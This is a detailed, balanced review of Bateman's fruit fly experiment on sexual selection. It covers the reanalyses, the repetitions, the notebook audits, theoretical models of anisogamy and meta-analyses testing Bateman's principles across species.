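Bateman's third comparison related the number of mates a fly had to the number of its offspring. The bottles in the notes had from 62 to 536 offspring, so raw numbers from different bottles were hard to combine. He instead plotted "relative fertility" against number of mates for each sex. Biologists now summarise this relationship as the Bateman gradient.

He drew one graph for series 1 to 4 and another for series 5 and 6. In both, males with more mates had more offspring. The graphs differ over females:

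- In series 1 to 4, which had 148 flies of each sex, a female's relative fertility went on rising as her number of mates rose, though less steeply than a male's.
- In series 5 and 6, which had 72 of each sex, it levelled off after the first mate.

Bateman said he separated series 5 and 6 because they "differed somewhat from the rest". He pointed to their descent from crosses with inbred strains, but Snyder and Gowaty object that the flies of series 4 had a similar history.

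The choice mattered because the two graphs support claims of different strength. If a female gains no offspring from a second mate, selection for number of offspring does not favor seeking one. If she gains some, but fewer than a male does, the sexes differ only in degree. Later authors have mostly reprinted the second graph, so many readers know only the version in which females gain nothing, which is based on about a third of the flies.

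Bateman's summary was more careful than the second graph alone would suggest. He wrote that number of mates and fertility were more strongly correlated in males, which is compatible with both graphs. He called the males' greater variance in number of mates a "sign" of selection among males, and the stronger correlation its "cause". Jones's index is based on the same distinction and combines the variance in mates with the slope.

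### From flies to nearly all animals, and to man

Bateman attributed the difference in slope to egg production, which he called "a severe strain" on a female's nutrition. He argued that a male seldom runs short of sperm and is limited by his matings. The experiment did not test this explanation, because he did not vary the flies' food or count eggs or sperm. The results would have been the same if something else had limited the females, such as the time a female takes before she will mate again.

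Wade and Shuster (2005), in *Don't Throw Bateman Out with the Bathwater!*, reprint the passage in which Bateman generalised his result. He reasoned that the division into large, immobile eggs and small, mobile sperm arose very early in evolution, so almost every species with separate sexes should show its effects.

Following Darwin, Bateman attributed the males' greater variance to competition between males and choice by females, and he expected selection to have made males eager and females discriminating. He may have been right about many animals, but he recorded no courtships, fights or refusals, so the eagerness and choosiness are predictions from his theory, not findings. He also suggested that stronger selection on males explains why they so often have the more extravagant ornaments. That was not a finding either, because apart from the markers and the flies' ages he recorded no traits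 that might have made one male more successful than another.

Bateman classed man as a "derived" monogamous species, meaning one whose ancestors had not been monogamous. By his own rule, monogamy with equal numbers of men and women should have removed the selection that makes the sexes differ, but he thought the difference "might be expected to persist as a relic" of the earlier mating system.

Bateman gave no human data for this claim. It depends on two things we can't learn from fruit flies: how unequally men reproduced in the distant past, and whether a disposition lasts once the selection that produced it has stopped. The claim also covers only eagerness to mate, not a desire to rank above other men or control them, which is the subject of premise 3.

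## What reanalysis and repetition of the experiment showed

Bateman took the males' greater variance as a sign of competition among males and choice by females. In 1985 William Sutherland argued that the same variances could arise without any competition or choice. From 2007 the evolutionary biologist Patricia Gowaty and her colleagues argued that Bateman's figures were unreliable. They re-examined his paper, repeated his experiment and finally worked through his notebooks.

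### Random mating with unequal waits

Sutherland's argument depends on how long a fly waits before it will mate again. Schärer, Rowe and Arnqvist (2012) explain in *Anisogamy, chance and the evolution of sex roles* that a long wait spreads matings more evenly, because a fly that has just mated is unavailable while others mate. If females wait longer than males, random mating will make the number of mates vary more among males than among females.

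Suppose three females mate once each, each with a male picked at random from the same three. One male gets all three females one time in nine, each male gets one female two times in nine, and the split is two, one and none the other six times. Although no male is better than another, the variance in the males' number of mates averages 1 by Bateman's formula, which divides by one less than the number of flies, while the females' variance is zero.

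Snyder and Gowaty tested the idea with a simulation built to resemble Bateman's bottles. Simulated flies mated with any receptive partner they met. Males could mate again after an hour and females after 36 hours. They ran 1,000 populations for each combination of group size and duration that Bateman had used. Male variance in number of mates was on average 3.14 times female variance, against 2.87 times in Bateman's data, a difference well within sampling error (p = 0.69). The variance in Bateman's data exceeded what the simulation produced in only one case, for females in the bottles with five flies of each sex.

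They chose 36 hours because they took most of Bateman's females to have mated at least twice. But in the three-day bottles with the most reliable records in his notebooks, only about a quarter of the females had more than one recorded mate. Correcting for this would not undermine the argument that random mating is enough, because a longer wait would have made the simulated females more alike and the ratio larger.

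Schärer and colleagues object to calling this explanation "chance". If both sexes waited equally long between matings, random mating would give them equal variances, so the sex difference comes from the unequal wait. The females' longer wait has evolved, and in fruit flies males partly cause it. A male's seminal fluid contains substances that make a female unreceptive, which lowers the risk that another male's sperm will compete with his. When experimenters stop males from transferring some of these substances, females mate again much sooner.

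Both points matter for premise 2, the claim that sexual selection causes the males' greater variance. A male's success in a bottle could have been luck, so the variance is not evidence that males with some particular quality won. But luck could produce a sex difference because females waited a long time before mating again, and competition among males may have caused that wait.

### Snyder and Gowaty's reanalysis

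Bateman had reported that males varied significantly more than females in number of offspring in eight of his nine groups of bottles. He had treated every fly as an independent observation, but flies in the same bottle are not independent, since an egg fertilised by one male is lost to his rivals. Snyder and Gowaty therefore repeated the tests with the number of bottles as the sample size. The difference was then significant in two of the nine groups for number of offspring and in two for number of mates.

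Even these four results depend on one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. None would remain under two-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in either direction. But the correction may be too strict. Nine bottles with three males each give nine separate estimates of how unequal males are, each based on two independent comparisons. That makes 18 independent comparisons, while Bateman's tests assumed 26 and Snyder and Gowaty's assumed eight.

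Male variance was also greater than female variance in all nine groups. Snyder and Gowaty combined the nine p-values with a standard method and found that male variance was significantly greater for both offspring (p < 0.001) and mates (p < 0.005). They accept that this supports Bateman if one ignores the faults in how he collected the data.

Snyder and Gowaty then redrew Bateman's two graphs as one. Across all the series, each additional mate was associated with about 28.5 more offspring for a male and 20.8 more for a female. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (21 to 36 for males, 13 to 29 for females). On this graph, a female's offspring number does not level off after her first mate. Snyder and Gowaty remark that Bateman could have claimed the first evidence that females benefit from having several mates.

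The single graph undermines the claim that Bateman's females gained nothing from extra mates, but it can't establish that they gained. Its line includes females with no mates, and Bateman inferred mates from offspring. Both can steepen the slope for females even if a second mate adds nothing. Some bottles also ran for four days instead of three, which gave flies time for more mates and more offspring.

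Snyder and Gowaty also found problems that no statistical correction could remove:

- Male fruit flies are sexually mature at one day old and females at about four. Many of Bateman's females were one day old at the start, so in a three-day bottle they would barely have matured before the end. This would have limited them to one mate and reduced the variance among females for a reason unrelated to selection.
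- Males had the higher average number of offspring in six of the nine groups, although the true averages must have been equal. Since variances tend to rise with averages, this would inflate the male variance.
- Double mutants made up only 18.7 per cent of the offspring in Bateman's example bottle. Snyder and Gowaty suspected that two different markers together often killed a fly, as two copies of most of the markers do.

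### The experiment repeated

Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012) repeated the experiment in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study* to find out whether the markers were killing offspring. They used the same mutations except Curly-Lobe, which they could no longer obtain and replaced with another wing mutation. They followed the breeding scheme of Bateman's first three series and set up 46 populations of three or five flies of each sex, 332 flies in all. These produced 8,093 adult offspring.

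| Markers on the offspring | Expected share | Number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each parent | 25% | 1,247 | 15% |
| The father's only | 25% | 2,401 | 30% |
| The mother's only | 25% | 2,102 | 26% |
| None | 25% | 2,343 | 29% |

The share of double mutants was below 25 per cent in all 46 populations and below 20 per cent in 44 of them. Sexual selection can't cause such a shortage, because a quarter of any pair's young should inherit both markers, even if some males father far more offspring than others.

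Gowaty and colleagues confirmed this by pairing one male with one female, so that no fly had a rival or a choice of mate. Double mutants still made up only 20.3 per cent of the offspring, compared with 16.5 per cent in the groups with the same markers. The researchers suggest the shortage was worse in groups because more females were laying eggs, so more larvae competed for food.

Some of the missing flies may have been alive but misclassified. Offspring that inherited both Microcephalous, which can remove the eyes, and Moire, which changes eye colour, often had no eyes, so the researchers would have recorded them as carrying only one marker. They don't know how often Bateman made the same mistake.

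More offspring also carried their father's marker (3,646) than their mother's (3,350). Flies with both markers count once for each parent, so the imbalance must come from flies with only one. The mothers' markers apparently did more harm than the fathers'. The 9 per cent excess in the fathers' totals is clear evidence of bias, but it is too small to explain Bateman's result. Raising every male's count by 9 per cent raises the male variance by about 18 per cent, whereas Bateman's male variances were typically about three times the female ones.

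### How dead offspring distort the count of mates

The missing double mutants distort the number of mates more, because they were Bateman's only evidence of who had mated with whom. If they make up 15 per cent of a pair's adult offspring instead of 25 per cent, the chance of missing a pair with ten offspring rises from 6 to 20 per cent. If a pair's two markers are always fatal together, its matings never appear in the record.

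Missing a single mating can greatly raise or lower the variance in number of mates in a bottle with few flies. If three males have two, one and one mates, the variance is 0.33, but it triples to 1 if the third male's only mate is missed. If they have three, one and no mates, the variance is 2.33, and missing one of the first male's mates lowers it to 1.

In the repeated experiment, 43 males and 21 females appeared to have had no mates. But 15 of those males had 245 offspring in total, and four of the females had 17. The females' result may be due to luck, since a fly with four marked offspring has a one-in-sixteen chance that none also carries the other parent's marker. The males averaged 16 marked offspring, which lowers the chance to about one in 65,000. Luck can't explain that, so deaths or misreadings must have removed the evidence of the males' matings. This happened to more males than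 females, so it probably exaggerated the sex difference in variance.

Gowaty and colleagues therefore did not calculate the variances or slopes from their own data, and said that doing so would be misleading. They showed that Bateman's method cannot test for sexual selection, although the paper's title could suggest that they looked for it and failed to find it. They recommended a different experiment, with wild-type flies, observed matings, harmless genetic markers and measurements of the traits that might affect mating.

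### Bateman's notebooks

The repetition could not show how badly the deaths had affected Bateman's own flies, because the strains might have changed in over 60 years. In 2011 Thierry Hoquet, a historian and philosopher of science, found 103 handwritten pages of Bateman's notes in the John Innes archive in Norwich, which made a direct check possible. The notes contain complete offspring counts for 65 bottles, two of which Bateman left out of the paper.

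Hoquet and colleagues tested each bottle against Mendel's rules. They rejected a bottle if its share of double mutants differed significantly from a quarter, if that share was about 21 per cent or less, or if the numbers of offspring assigned to mothers and to fathers were too far apart. They rejected 27 of the 65 bottles, two of them because they had too many double mutants.

The shortage of double mutants was milder in the notebooks, where they made up 22.3 per cent of all offspring, than in the repetition. It was concentrated in series 6, which had the longest inbreeding. Double mutants made up 18.9 per cent of the offspring in that series, where all 17 bottles failed, and 24.3 per cent in series 1 to 5.

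This matters most for Bateman's famous second graph, which covers series 5 and 6, because 17 of its 24 bottles failed the check. Only nine of the 39 bottles in the notebooks for series 1 to 4 failed. The second graph, in which females gain nothing from a second mate, is therefore based on less reliable data than the first, in which they do gain.

Hoquet and colleagues then tested Bateman's three predictions separately in each of the 38 bottles that passed. The counts of which sex varied more are this report's own, added up from their tables.

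| | Male variance larger | Female variance larger | Equal | Bottles where the test was possible | Significant sex difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of offspring | 32 | 6 | 0 | 38 | 4 |
| Number of mates | 26 | 3 | 9 | 23 | 1 |
| Slope of offspring on mates | | | | 22 | 0 |

They concluded that Bateman's data are inconsistent with his principles. The last column seems to support their conclusion, and one of its four differences in offspring variance narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.0516). But a test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one.

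### What such small bottles could have shown

The two-tailed F test of variances divides the larger variance by the smaller. With three flies of each sex, as in 30 of the 38 bottles, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level only if one variance is at least 39 times the other. With five of each sex, the ratio must be at least about 9.6.

Bateman's pooled figures suggest that male variance in number of offspring was three times female variance. If that ratio was right and offspring numbers followed a bell-shaped curve, the test would detect the males' excess in about 7 per cent of the three-fly bottles and 14 per cent of the five-fly bottles, or about three of the 38 bottles. Hoquet and colleagues found four, or three by the strict standard, and the males varied more in all of them. If the sexes did not differ, we would expect about one such result. The outcome therefore roughly matches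 Bateman's claim, but the numbers are too small to rule out luck.

For number of mates, the test could not have given a significant result in any of the 30 small bottles, whatever the flies did. The smallest nonzero variance among three flies is 0.33, when they have one, one and two mates, and the largest is 3, when they have three, none and none. One variance can therefore be at most nine times the other, but the test requires a ratio of 39. Male variance was greater in all eight larger bottles, and significantly so in one.

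The test also can't be calculated when one sex has no variance. The table therefore marks it as not applicable for the series 3 bottle in which one male mated with all three females, although the sexes differed there about as much as they could. This happened in 15 bottles. In nine of them, the females all had the same number of mates and the males did not. The reverse was true in two, and neither sex varied in the other four.

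The comparison of slopes has similar limits. In bottles with three flies of each sex, the researchers fitted each sex's line to only three points. With so few points, the difference between two lines has to be enormous to be significant. In 16 bottles they couldn't compare the slopes, mostly because every fly of one sex had the same number of mates. So the lack of significant differences isn't evidence that the slopes were the same.

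Hoquet and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the bottles may have been too small to reveal sex differences, that larger samples might have given Bateman convincing evidence, and that their results don't predict what other experiments on fruit flies or other species will find. But they refuse to combine the bottles. Flies can compete for mates or choose among them only within a bottle, they argue, so pooling flies from different bottles makes no sense as a test of sexual selection. They add that a combined test would be valid only if the bottles were a random sample and the effect was consistent across them.

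The argument is good against Bateman's own analysis, which treated flies from many bottles as a single sample. It is weaker against counting the bottles in which males varied more than females, because that count compares each male only with the other males in his bottle. If the two sexes were equally likely to vary more, a split at least as extreme as 32 to 6 would occur about once in 40,000 tries. A random sample is needed to generalise from the bottles, but not to describe what happened in them. Hoquet and colleagues themselves compare bottles when addressing a different question. They found that bottles with more variance in number of mates had more variance in number of offspring, for both sexes, and took this as evidence against Bateman.

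In the bottles with the best records, males usually varied more than females in both offspring and mates, so the notebooks don't show that Bateman was wrong about his flies. They can't show why males varied more, because the immature females and the unequal waits affected these bottles too. Passing the Mendelian check is also weak evidence that a bottle's data are sound if it had few offspring.

The tables allow a small test of Sutherland's explanation. In ten of the three-fly bottles, every female had exactly one recorded mate, as in the lottery described earlier. One male had all three females in one of these bottles, the males had two, one and no mates in six, and each male had one mate in the other three. If mating were random, the expected numbers of bottles with these splits would be 1.1, 6.7 and 2.2. The results are consistent with chance, though ten bottles are too few to rule out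 some competition.

Because of these faults, Janicke and colleagues had good reason to leave the 1948 data out of their 2016 synthesis of animal studies. The evidence for or against Bateman's principles in fruit flies now comes from newer experiments.

### Fruit flies with observed matings

In recent experiments, researchers watch the flies mate instead of inferring mates from the offspring, which avoids the worst weakness of Bateman's method. They mark each fly with a dot of paint to tell individuals apart, and use eye colour to identify a particular male's daughters.

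Morimoto, McDonald and colleagues (2019), in *Sex peptide receptor-regulated polyandry modulates the balance*, used this approach to change how soon females mate again. Sex peptide, a substance in seminal fluid, helps make females unreceptive, and females without the receptor for it recover much faster. The researchers watched 58 groups of four males and four females for four hours a day over four days. In half the groups, the females lacked the receptor.

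Females without the receptor had more mates, and the males in their groups differed less in how many mates they had. Number of mates accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variance in male reproductive success in the normal groups, but only 13.6 per cent in the groups without the receptor. The share of each female's offspring that a male fathered accounted for 43.7 per cent in the normal groups and 63.6 per cent in the groups without the receptor. This fits Sutherland's reasoning, since shortening the females' wait between matings made the males differ less in number of mates. It also shows that competition among males shifted towards fertilisation. The comparison covers only males, so it can't show which sex varied more.

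Grant McDonald and others from that team later studied both sexes, in *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection*. They watched 82 groups of eight flies for four hours a day over three days. Each group had six males and two females, four of each, or three males and five females. For each group they counted the offspring of every female and the daughters of one male.

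Males that mated with more females had more offspring, and the slope was steep at every sex ratio. Females gained no detectable benefit from extra mates (p = 0.82). Males also varied more than females in reproductive success and in number of mates. When matings were observed, the results therefore matched the pattern Bateman claimed, including the flat female line, which he had based largely on faulty bottles.

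His explanation has less support. The opportunity for selection, I, was 0.85 for males where females were more numerous, 1.56 where the sexes were equal and 2.60 where males were more numerous. The rise also appeared when McDonald and his colleagues redistributed each group's matings at random, 10,000 times for each sex ratio, so it need not reflect fiercer competition among more crowded males. At all three sex ratios, the males' variance in number of mates was no greater than the random matings produced.

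Only the females departed from chance. Their numbers of mates were more even than random mating would produce, again at every sex ratio. Females may stop mating once they have enough sperm, or males may prefer females that have not yet mated. The experiment could not separate these explanations, but either would produce a sex difference in mating variance without some males monopolising the females.

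The test may have missed some competition. The researchers raised all the flies under the same standard conditions, which probably made the males more alike than wild males. Both types of male also had eye mutations that can impair vision. The researchers did not measure any trait that might have made one male more successful than another.

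## Whether egg and sperm numbers explain the sex difference

Bateman held that males compete because females make far fewer gametes (eggs or sperm) than males do. He supported this with a few sentences of reasoning and no data, so the faults in his fruit fly experiment don't count against it. If the reasoning is right, premise 2 has some support that doesn't depend on that experiment.

The claim needed proof because males' surplus of sperm does not by itself give them more offspring. When there are as many males as females, both sexes must average the same number of offspring, as in the two villages, even if each male makes a billion sperm. The surplus matters only if an extra mate adds more offspring for a male than for a female.

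Observing animals can't cleanly settle whether gamete numbers cause the sex difference, because males and females usually differ in other ways too, such as which of them carries the fertilised eggs. Most models of competition for mates don't help either, because they neither define the sexes nor connect gamete size to selection, according to a recent survey cited in *The correlation between anisogamy and sexual selection intensity* (Lehtonen and Parker, 2024). To show that gamete numbers can explain the difference, a model has to start with two sexes that differ only in how many gametes they make, and derive a steeper Bateman gradient for the sex that makes more.

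### Lehtonen's three models

Lehtonen assumed a large population with equal numbers of two types, x and y. Everyone mates equally often except one rare mutant, and the models calculate how the mutant's number of offspring changes with its number of mates. "Female" is only a label for the type with fewer gametes. When N_x gametes of one type meet N_y of the other, the number of fertilisations is:

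f = N_x N_y (e^(aN_x) − e^(aN_y)) ÷ (N_x e^(aN_x) − N_y e^(aN_y))

The formula comes from the physics of particles that meet and fuse, and *a* measures how easily they fuse. Swapping x and y leaves the result unchanged, so the formula is the same for both sexes. Nearly every gamete of the scarcer type fuses when *a* is large, but many gametes of both types never fuse when *a* is small.

In the first model, pairs release their gametes into a nest, and the mutant brings extra partners to its own nest. In the second, animals spawn in groups, and the mutant spreads its gametes over more groups than the others. The third adds another sex difference, fertilisation inside the female.

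Henshaw, Jones and Schärer (2022), in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings*, illustrate the models with ten eggs per female and 100 sperm per male. With those numbers, and with everyone but the mutant mating once, Lehtonen's equations give these numbers of fertilised eggs:

| Model | Fertilisation | One mate, either sex | Female with two mates | Male with two mates |
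|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nest | Efficient (*a* = 1) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1. Nest | Inefficient (*a* = 0.01) | 6.2 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 2. Groups | Efficient | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2. Groups | Inefficient | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 3. Internal | Efficient | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3. Internal | Inefficient | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.6 |

With efficient fertilisation, one male's sperm are enough for all of a female's eggs, so a second mate doesn't increase her number of offspring. A male has 90 sperm left over after fertilising one female's eggs, so he can double his offspring by mating with a second female. This confirms Bateman's claim in the first two models, where the sexes differ only in gamete number.

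The sex difference narrows when sperm are scarce, because both sexes in the nest then gain from surrounding their gametes with more of the opposite type, although the male still gains more. Lehtonen found that, with external fertilisation, inefficient fertilisation could push the male and female Bateman gradients towards equality but not reverse them.

With internal fertilisation, a second mate can benefit a female more than a male. A female who mates with a second male doubles the sperm around her eggs, while a male who mates with a second female has to divide his sperm between the two. In the last row of the table, a second mate is worth 2.4 fertilised eggs to a female and 1.4 to a male. This reversal happens only if the gap in gamete numbers is fairly small. If each male makes 1,000 sperm, a second mate adds almost nothing for the female and nearly doubles the male's total. Henshaw and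 colleagues doubt that the reversal matters in nature, because severe sperm shortage is probably rare in species with internal fertilisation.

Males also gain less from each extra mate when everyone else mates often. If fertilisation is internal and efficient and all the others mate twice, a male who takes a third mate fertilises 12 eggs instead of 10, because he divides his sperm among more females and competes with a rival's sperm in each. Bateman attributed the sex difference to competition among sperm, but in these models such competition reduces it.

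Henshaw and colleagues point out that the mutant gets its extra mates as if an experimenter had supplied them, whereas a real male may have to search or fight for them. The models also leave out care by fathers, so they can't explain why females have the steeper gradient in some species.

### From a steeper slope to competing males

Parker has proposed a longer sequence, the "sexual cascade", to connect gamete numbers with fighting and display. It starts with the origin of the two gamete sizes, which he, Robin Baker and Vic Smith modelled in 1972. According to *The Legacy of Parker, Baker and Smith 1972*, their model was the first explanation based on selection among individuals. In the model, selection favours both making many gametes and making well-provisioned ones. These pressures conflict, so two types of parent evolve, one making many gametes and the other making well-provisioned ones.

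*Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy* (Janicke, Arnqvist and colleagues, including Parker and Lehtonen, 2026) summarises the later steps. Competition among sperm released into water favoured more mobile males, which could get closer to the eggs. Mobility intensified competition before mating. On land this became associated with internal fertilisation, and the sex roles that Darwin described became more widespread.

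At each step, males need a reason to put resources into winning mates instead of making sperm, and Lehtonen's formula provides one. With ten eggs, 100 sperm and efficient fertilisation, a male in a monogamous pair could make half as many sperm and still fertilise every egg, whereas a female who made half as many eggs would lose half her offspring. Even against a rival with 100 sperm, a male who halved his own would reduce his share of the eggs only from a half to a third.

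In 2021, Judit Mokos and colleagues challenged the cascade. They compared species and found no relationship between the strength of sexual selection and the difference in size between eggs and sperm. Lehtonen and Parker replied that the theory does not predict one. If females make ten eggs, 90 per cent of a male's sperm go unused when he makes 100, and 99 per cent when he makes 1,000. Nearly all animals are far beyond this range, so a larger size difference has almost no effect on the share of sperm that go unused, or on sexual selection.

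Janicke (2024, *Anisogamy and the Darwin–Bateman paradigm*) then tested the male and female gradients separately, using 76 estimates for each sex from 48 species. Neither was related to the size gap between eggs and sperm. He noted that the earlier relationship had appeared only among species with unusually small gaps, such as fruit flies with giant sperm.

The reply is fair, since Lehtonen and Parker had published models with this levelling-off in 2016, before the challenge. But it makes the theory harder to test in animals, because almost every species is on the same flat part of the curve. Janicke accepts that the evidence is correlational and that the ideal test would compare lineages in which unequal gametes evolved independently. Mokos, Scheuring and colleagues answered in *Anisogamy and sex roles* (2024), stressing how variable sex roles are and calling for a more comprehensive approach.

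### Parental care and the number of available mates

Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, accept that unequal gametes leave more males than females looking for mates, but deny that this alone makes males compete and females care for young. Among fish genera with parental care, male-only care is nine times as common as female-only care, even though male fish, like other males, make more gametes than females do.

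One of Trivers's two reasons for expecting the sex roles to diverge was that a female has already invested more in her young and so has more to lose by deserting them. Kokko and Jennions reject this as the "Concorde fallacy", because a parent's best choice depends on what it can still gain, not on what it has already invested.

Trivers's other reason was that males who face competition will evolve to compete harder. But they could also evolve to care more for their young. If eight males are looking for mates and only two females are available, a male who deserts his young is unlikely to find a new mate soon. He may leave more offspring by staying, provided his help keeps more of his young alive. On average, males can't replace lost young faster than females can, because each offspring has one father and one mother. Biologists call this constraint the Fisher condition, and Jennions and Fromhage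 (2017, *Not all sex ratios are equal*) consider it essential to any model of how sex roles evolve.

Something else must therefore push the roles apart, and Kokko and Jennions propose three candidates. The first is that females mate with several males, so a father may be caring for another male's young. The second is that competing kills more adults than caring does, so the surviving males have many females each and gain by deserting. The third is sexual selection. In the second imaginary village, the four married men average 2.5 wives, while all ten men average one. The married men can expect to do better than average again if they have some lasting quality that women prefer, but not if they were merely lucky. In this account, the usual sex roles require strong, non-random differences among males, so they don't follow from gamete numbers alone.

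Kokko and Jennions had concluded that without these extra factors the sexes would evolve towards equal care, but a later revision of the model showed that this does not follow. Multiple fathers and sexual selection had much the same effects as before. Janicke reports that when modellers let care and competitive traits evolve together, a small initial difference in investment tends to grow, as Trivers had argued. But he also describes one model in which males' smaller gametes led to equal care or to more care by males, and another in which low population density favoured competitive traits in both sexes.

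### One rule for both sexes

Gowaty and Hubbell start from the circumstances of an individual of either sex and ask when it should accept a potential mate and when it should wait for a better one. Ah‐King and Gowaty (2016), in *A conceptual review of mate choice*, list the variables in their "switch point theorem":

- the chance of surviving from one period to the next;
- the chance of meeting a potential mate in that time;
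- how long the animal is unavailable after mating;
- how many potential mates there are;
- how much they differ in the offspring they would bring.

The following simplified calculation is the same for males and females. An animal will mate only once. Half of its potential mates would bring it ten offspring and the other half four, and it has just met one of the poorer ones. If it meets a potential mate every day and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day, holding out for a better one brings 8.2 offspring on average, so it should wait. If its daily chance of survival is 50 per cent, waiting brings only 3.3, so it should accept. It should also accept if its daily chance of survival is 90 per cent but it meets a potential mate only one day in ten.

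Gowaty and Hubbell conclude that selection should favour individuals who adjust to their circumstances over those whose sex determines whether they are eager or choosy. Ah-King and Gowaty found 198 empirical studies of whether choosiness changes within a sex, and only 16 showed no change. These studies probably over-represent positive results, since researchers tend to look for changes where they expect them. They are still strong evidence against Bateman's view that eagerness is fixed in males and choosiness is fixed in females.

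The theorem is weaker evidence against the gamete theory, because both sexes can follow one rule and still behave differently when their circumstances differ. In Lehtonen and Parker's account, males are usually unavailable for less time after mating than females, because replacing sperm takes less time than producing a clutch of eggs. The gamete theory can therefore explain why the sexes differ in one of the theorem's variables, and the theorem explains how behaviour changes with that variable.

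### Raising offspring instead of winning mates

The evolutionary biologist Joan Roughgarden rejects sexual selection altogether. *Explaining sex* (Roughgarden 2025) contrasts it with "social selection", in which success is measured by offspring raised, not matings. In her account, males and females bargain over the division of labour, and who does what depends on local conditions. She also disputes that the two gamete sizes arose from a conflict. She argues that they arose because a cloud of many tiny gametes and a cloud of large ones make more contacts in seawater than two clouds of medium-sized ones.

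Roughgarden's main objection concerns species with reversed roles, which she calls a "fatal flaw". Male pipefish and jacanas (tropical wading birds) make tiny sperm, as all males do, but the females compete for mates. Roles can also change within a species. Male katydids, a kind of bush cricket, give females a nutritious package with their sperm. Females compete for males when other food is scarce, and the usual roles return when it is plentiful.

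These cases refute any claim that gamete size fixes sex roles, but not Lehtonen's result, which concerns the value of an extra mate when both sexes supply only gametes. That result doesn't cover males that provide food or brood. Her account of the origin of gametes is also compatible with his models, which start with many sperm and few eggs, however these evolved.

Roughgarden makes a stronger objection when she argues that a shortage of available males describes role reversal without explaining it. Gamete numbers can't explain why males took on the brooding. She acknowledges that more empirical work is needed to determine whether her theory of social selection is true.

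Janicke and colleagues reply to the critics that the theory does not depend on Bateman's data, and that repetitions of his experiment designed to avoid its faults "consistently support all the conclusions he drew". That claim is too strong for Bateman's explanation of the sex difference, because in the recent experiment at three sex ratios, random mating could account for the variance in how many mates males had.

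### A plant without courtship

If gamete numbers matter in themselves, the pattern should also appear in organisms that can't court or fight. Tonnabel, David and Pannell (2019), in *Do metrics of sexual selection conform to Bateman's principles*, tested this with *Mercurialis annua*, a wind-pollinated herb with separate male and female plants. They grew two gardens in Montpellier, each a square grid of 100 pots with one male and one female in every pot. The pots were a metre apart in one garden and 20 centimetres apart in the other. They counted each female's seeds and used genetic testing to identify the fathers of a sample of the seeds.

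| | Sparse garden: females | Sparse garden: males | Dense garden: females | Dense garden: males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| I_s | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Males had higher values in both gardens, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the sexes did not overlap. Males with more mates fathered more seeds, but females with more mates did not produce more seeds, and in the sparse garden they tended to produce slightly fewer.

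These figures probably exaggerate the contrast between the sexes. Tonnabel and colleagues tested only about six seeds per female and found nearly five fathers among them, so they must have missed many mates. Counting mates this roughly flattens the female slope and, as in the junglefowl, can steepen the male one. They acknowledge this bias but think it unlikely to explain the whole male slope.

Chance also accounts for part of the males' inequality. Males averaged 4.6 mates in the sparse garden and 5.0 in the dense one, so by the lottery rule I_s would be about 0.2 even if all males were equivalent. The observed I_s in the sparse garden was barely higher, at 0.26, with an interval that includes 0.2. In the dense garden it was 0.43, about twice the value expected by chance.

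Unlike Bateman, Tonnabel and colleagues also looked for a trait that could explain the males' success. Males whose pollen travelled further had more mates in both gardens, while the amount of pollen made no detectable difference. This is the kind of evidence premise 2 requires, but the distances came from a model fitted to the same paternity data, which may have produced part of the relationship. The study also can't separate the effect of gamete numbers from that of parental investment, because the females provision the seeds. Results from other plants are mixed on which sex varies more.

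Theory therefore partly supports premise 2. Lehtonen's models give a reason, independent of Bateman's flies, to expect an extra mate to add more to a male's offspring than to a female's, unless sperm are scarce or fathers provide care. But every animal in the models except the single mutant has the same number of mates, so they can't show that some males will get many mates and others none, or identify a trait that would cause this difference. Researchers have to measure how much of males' greater variance is due to sexual selection in each species.

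## What meta-analyses find across animal species

Lehtonen's models give a reason to expect an extra mate to increase a male's number of offspring more than a female's, but they don't show how often this happens in real animals or how large the difference is. To find out, biologists use meta-analyses, which convert results from studies of many species to a common scale, called an effect size, and average them, giving more weight to more precise studies. These meta-analyses also let the true sex difference vary between studies and account for similarities between related species, so that ten kinds of fruit fly don't count as ten independent tests.

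### The 2016 synthesis

Janicke and colleagues published the main synthesis in 2016. They searched a database for papers that mentioned Bateman, the opportunity for selection or selection gradients, and found 2,159 candidates. They found 22 more by following up citations. They also asked for unpublished data on a mailing list for evolutionary biologists but received none.

The researchers kept only studies that reported I_s or the Bateman gradient and covered both sexes. This removed 42 studies that gave only I and 53 that covered only one sex. They dropped three more because of their design. One was Bateman's own, because repeating it had exposed faults, and one of the other two was about fitness at the Academy Awards. That left 72 studies of 66 species. For 43 of the studies, the published results were not enough to calculate an effect size, so the researchers used raw data and graphs or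 wrote to the original authors.

The effect size for I and I_s is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the male to the female coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which equals the square root of I or I_s. An effect size of zero means that the sexes vary equally, and 0.69 means that the male coefficient is twice the female one. The effect size for the Bateman gradient is Hedges' d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. It was calculated from each study's test statistics, so it reflects how clearly the male and female slopes differ relative to the scatter in the data, not how many more offspring a male gains per mate.

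| Measure | Estimates | Average sex difference | 95% interval | P | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 81 | 0.432 | 0.06 to 0.80 | 0.022 | Male coefficient of variation 1.5 times the female (1.1 to 2.2) |
| I_s | 88 | 0.151 | −0.15 to 0.46 | 0.343 | Male coefficient of variation 1.2 times the female (0.9 to 1.6) |
| Bateman gradient | 76 | 0.344 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.033 | Male slope steeper by about a third of a standard deviation |

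The intervals follow from the published standard errors. A positive number means a larger value in males.

Since I is the square of the coefficient of variation, a ratio of 1.5 means that male I is about 2.4 times female I. That is a modest difference. In the earlier example of six males and six females, the male coefficient of variation was nearly nine times the female one.

The intervals for I and the gradient only just exclude zero. Neither result would pass a standard correction for running three tests, which requires a P value below 0.017. That correction is harsh here because the three measures tend to rise and fall together across species and Bateman predicted all three differences in advance.

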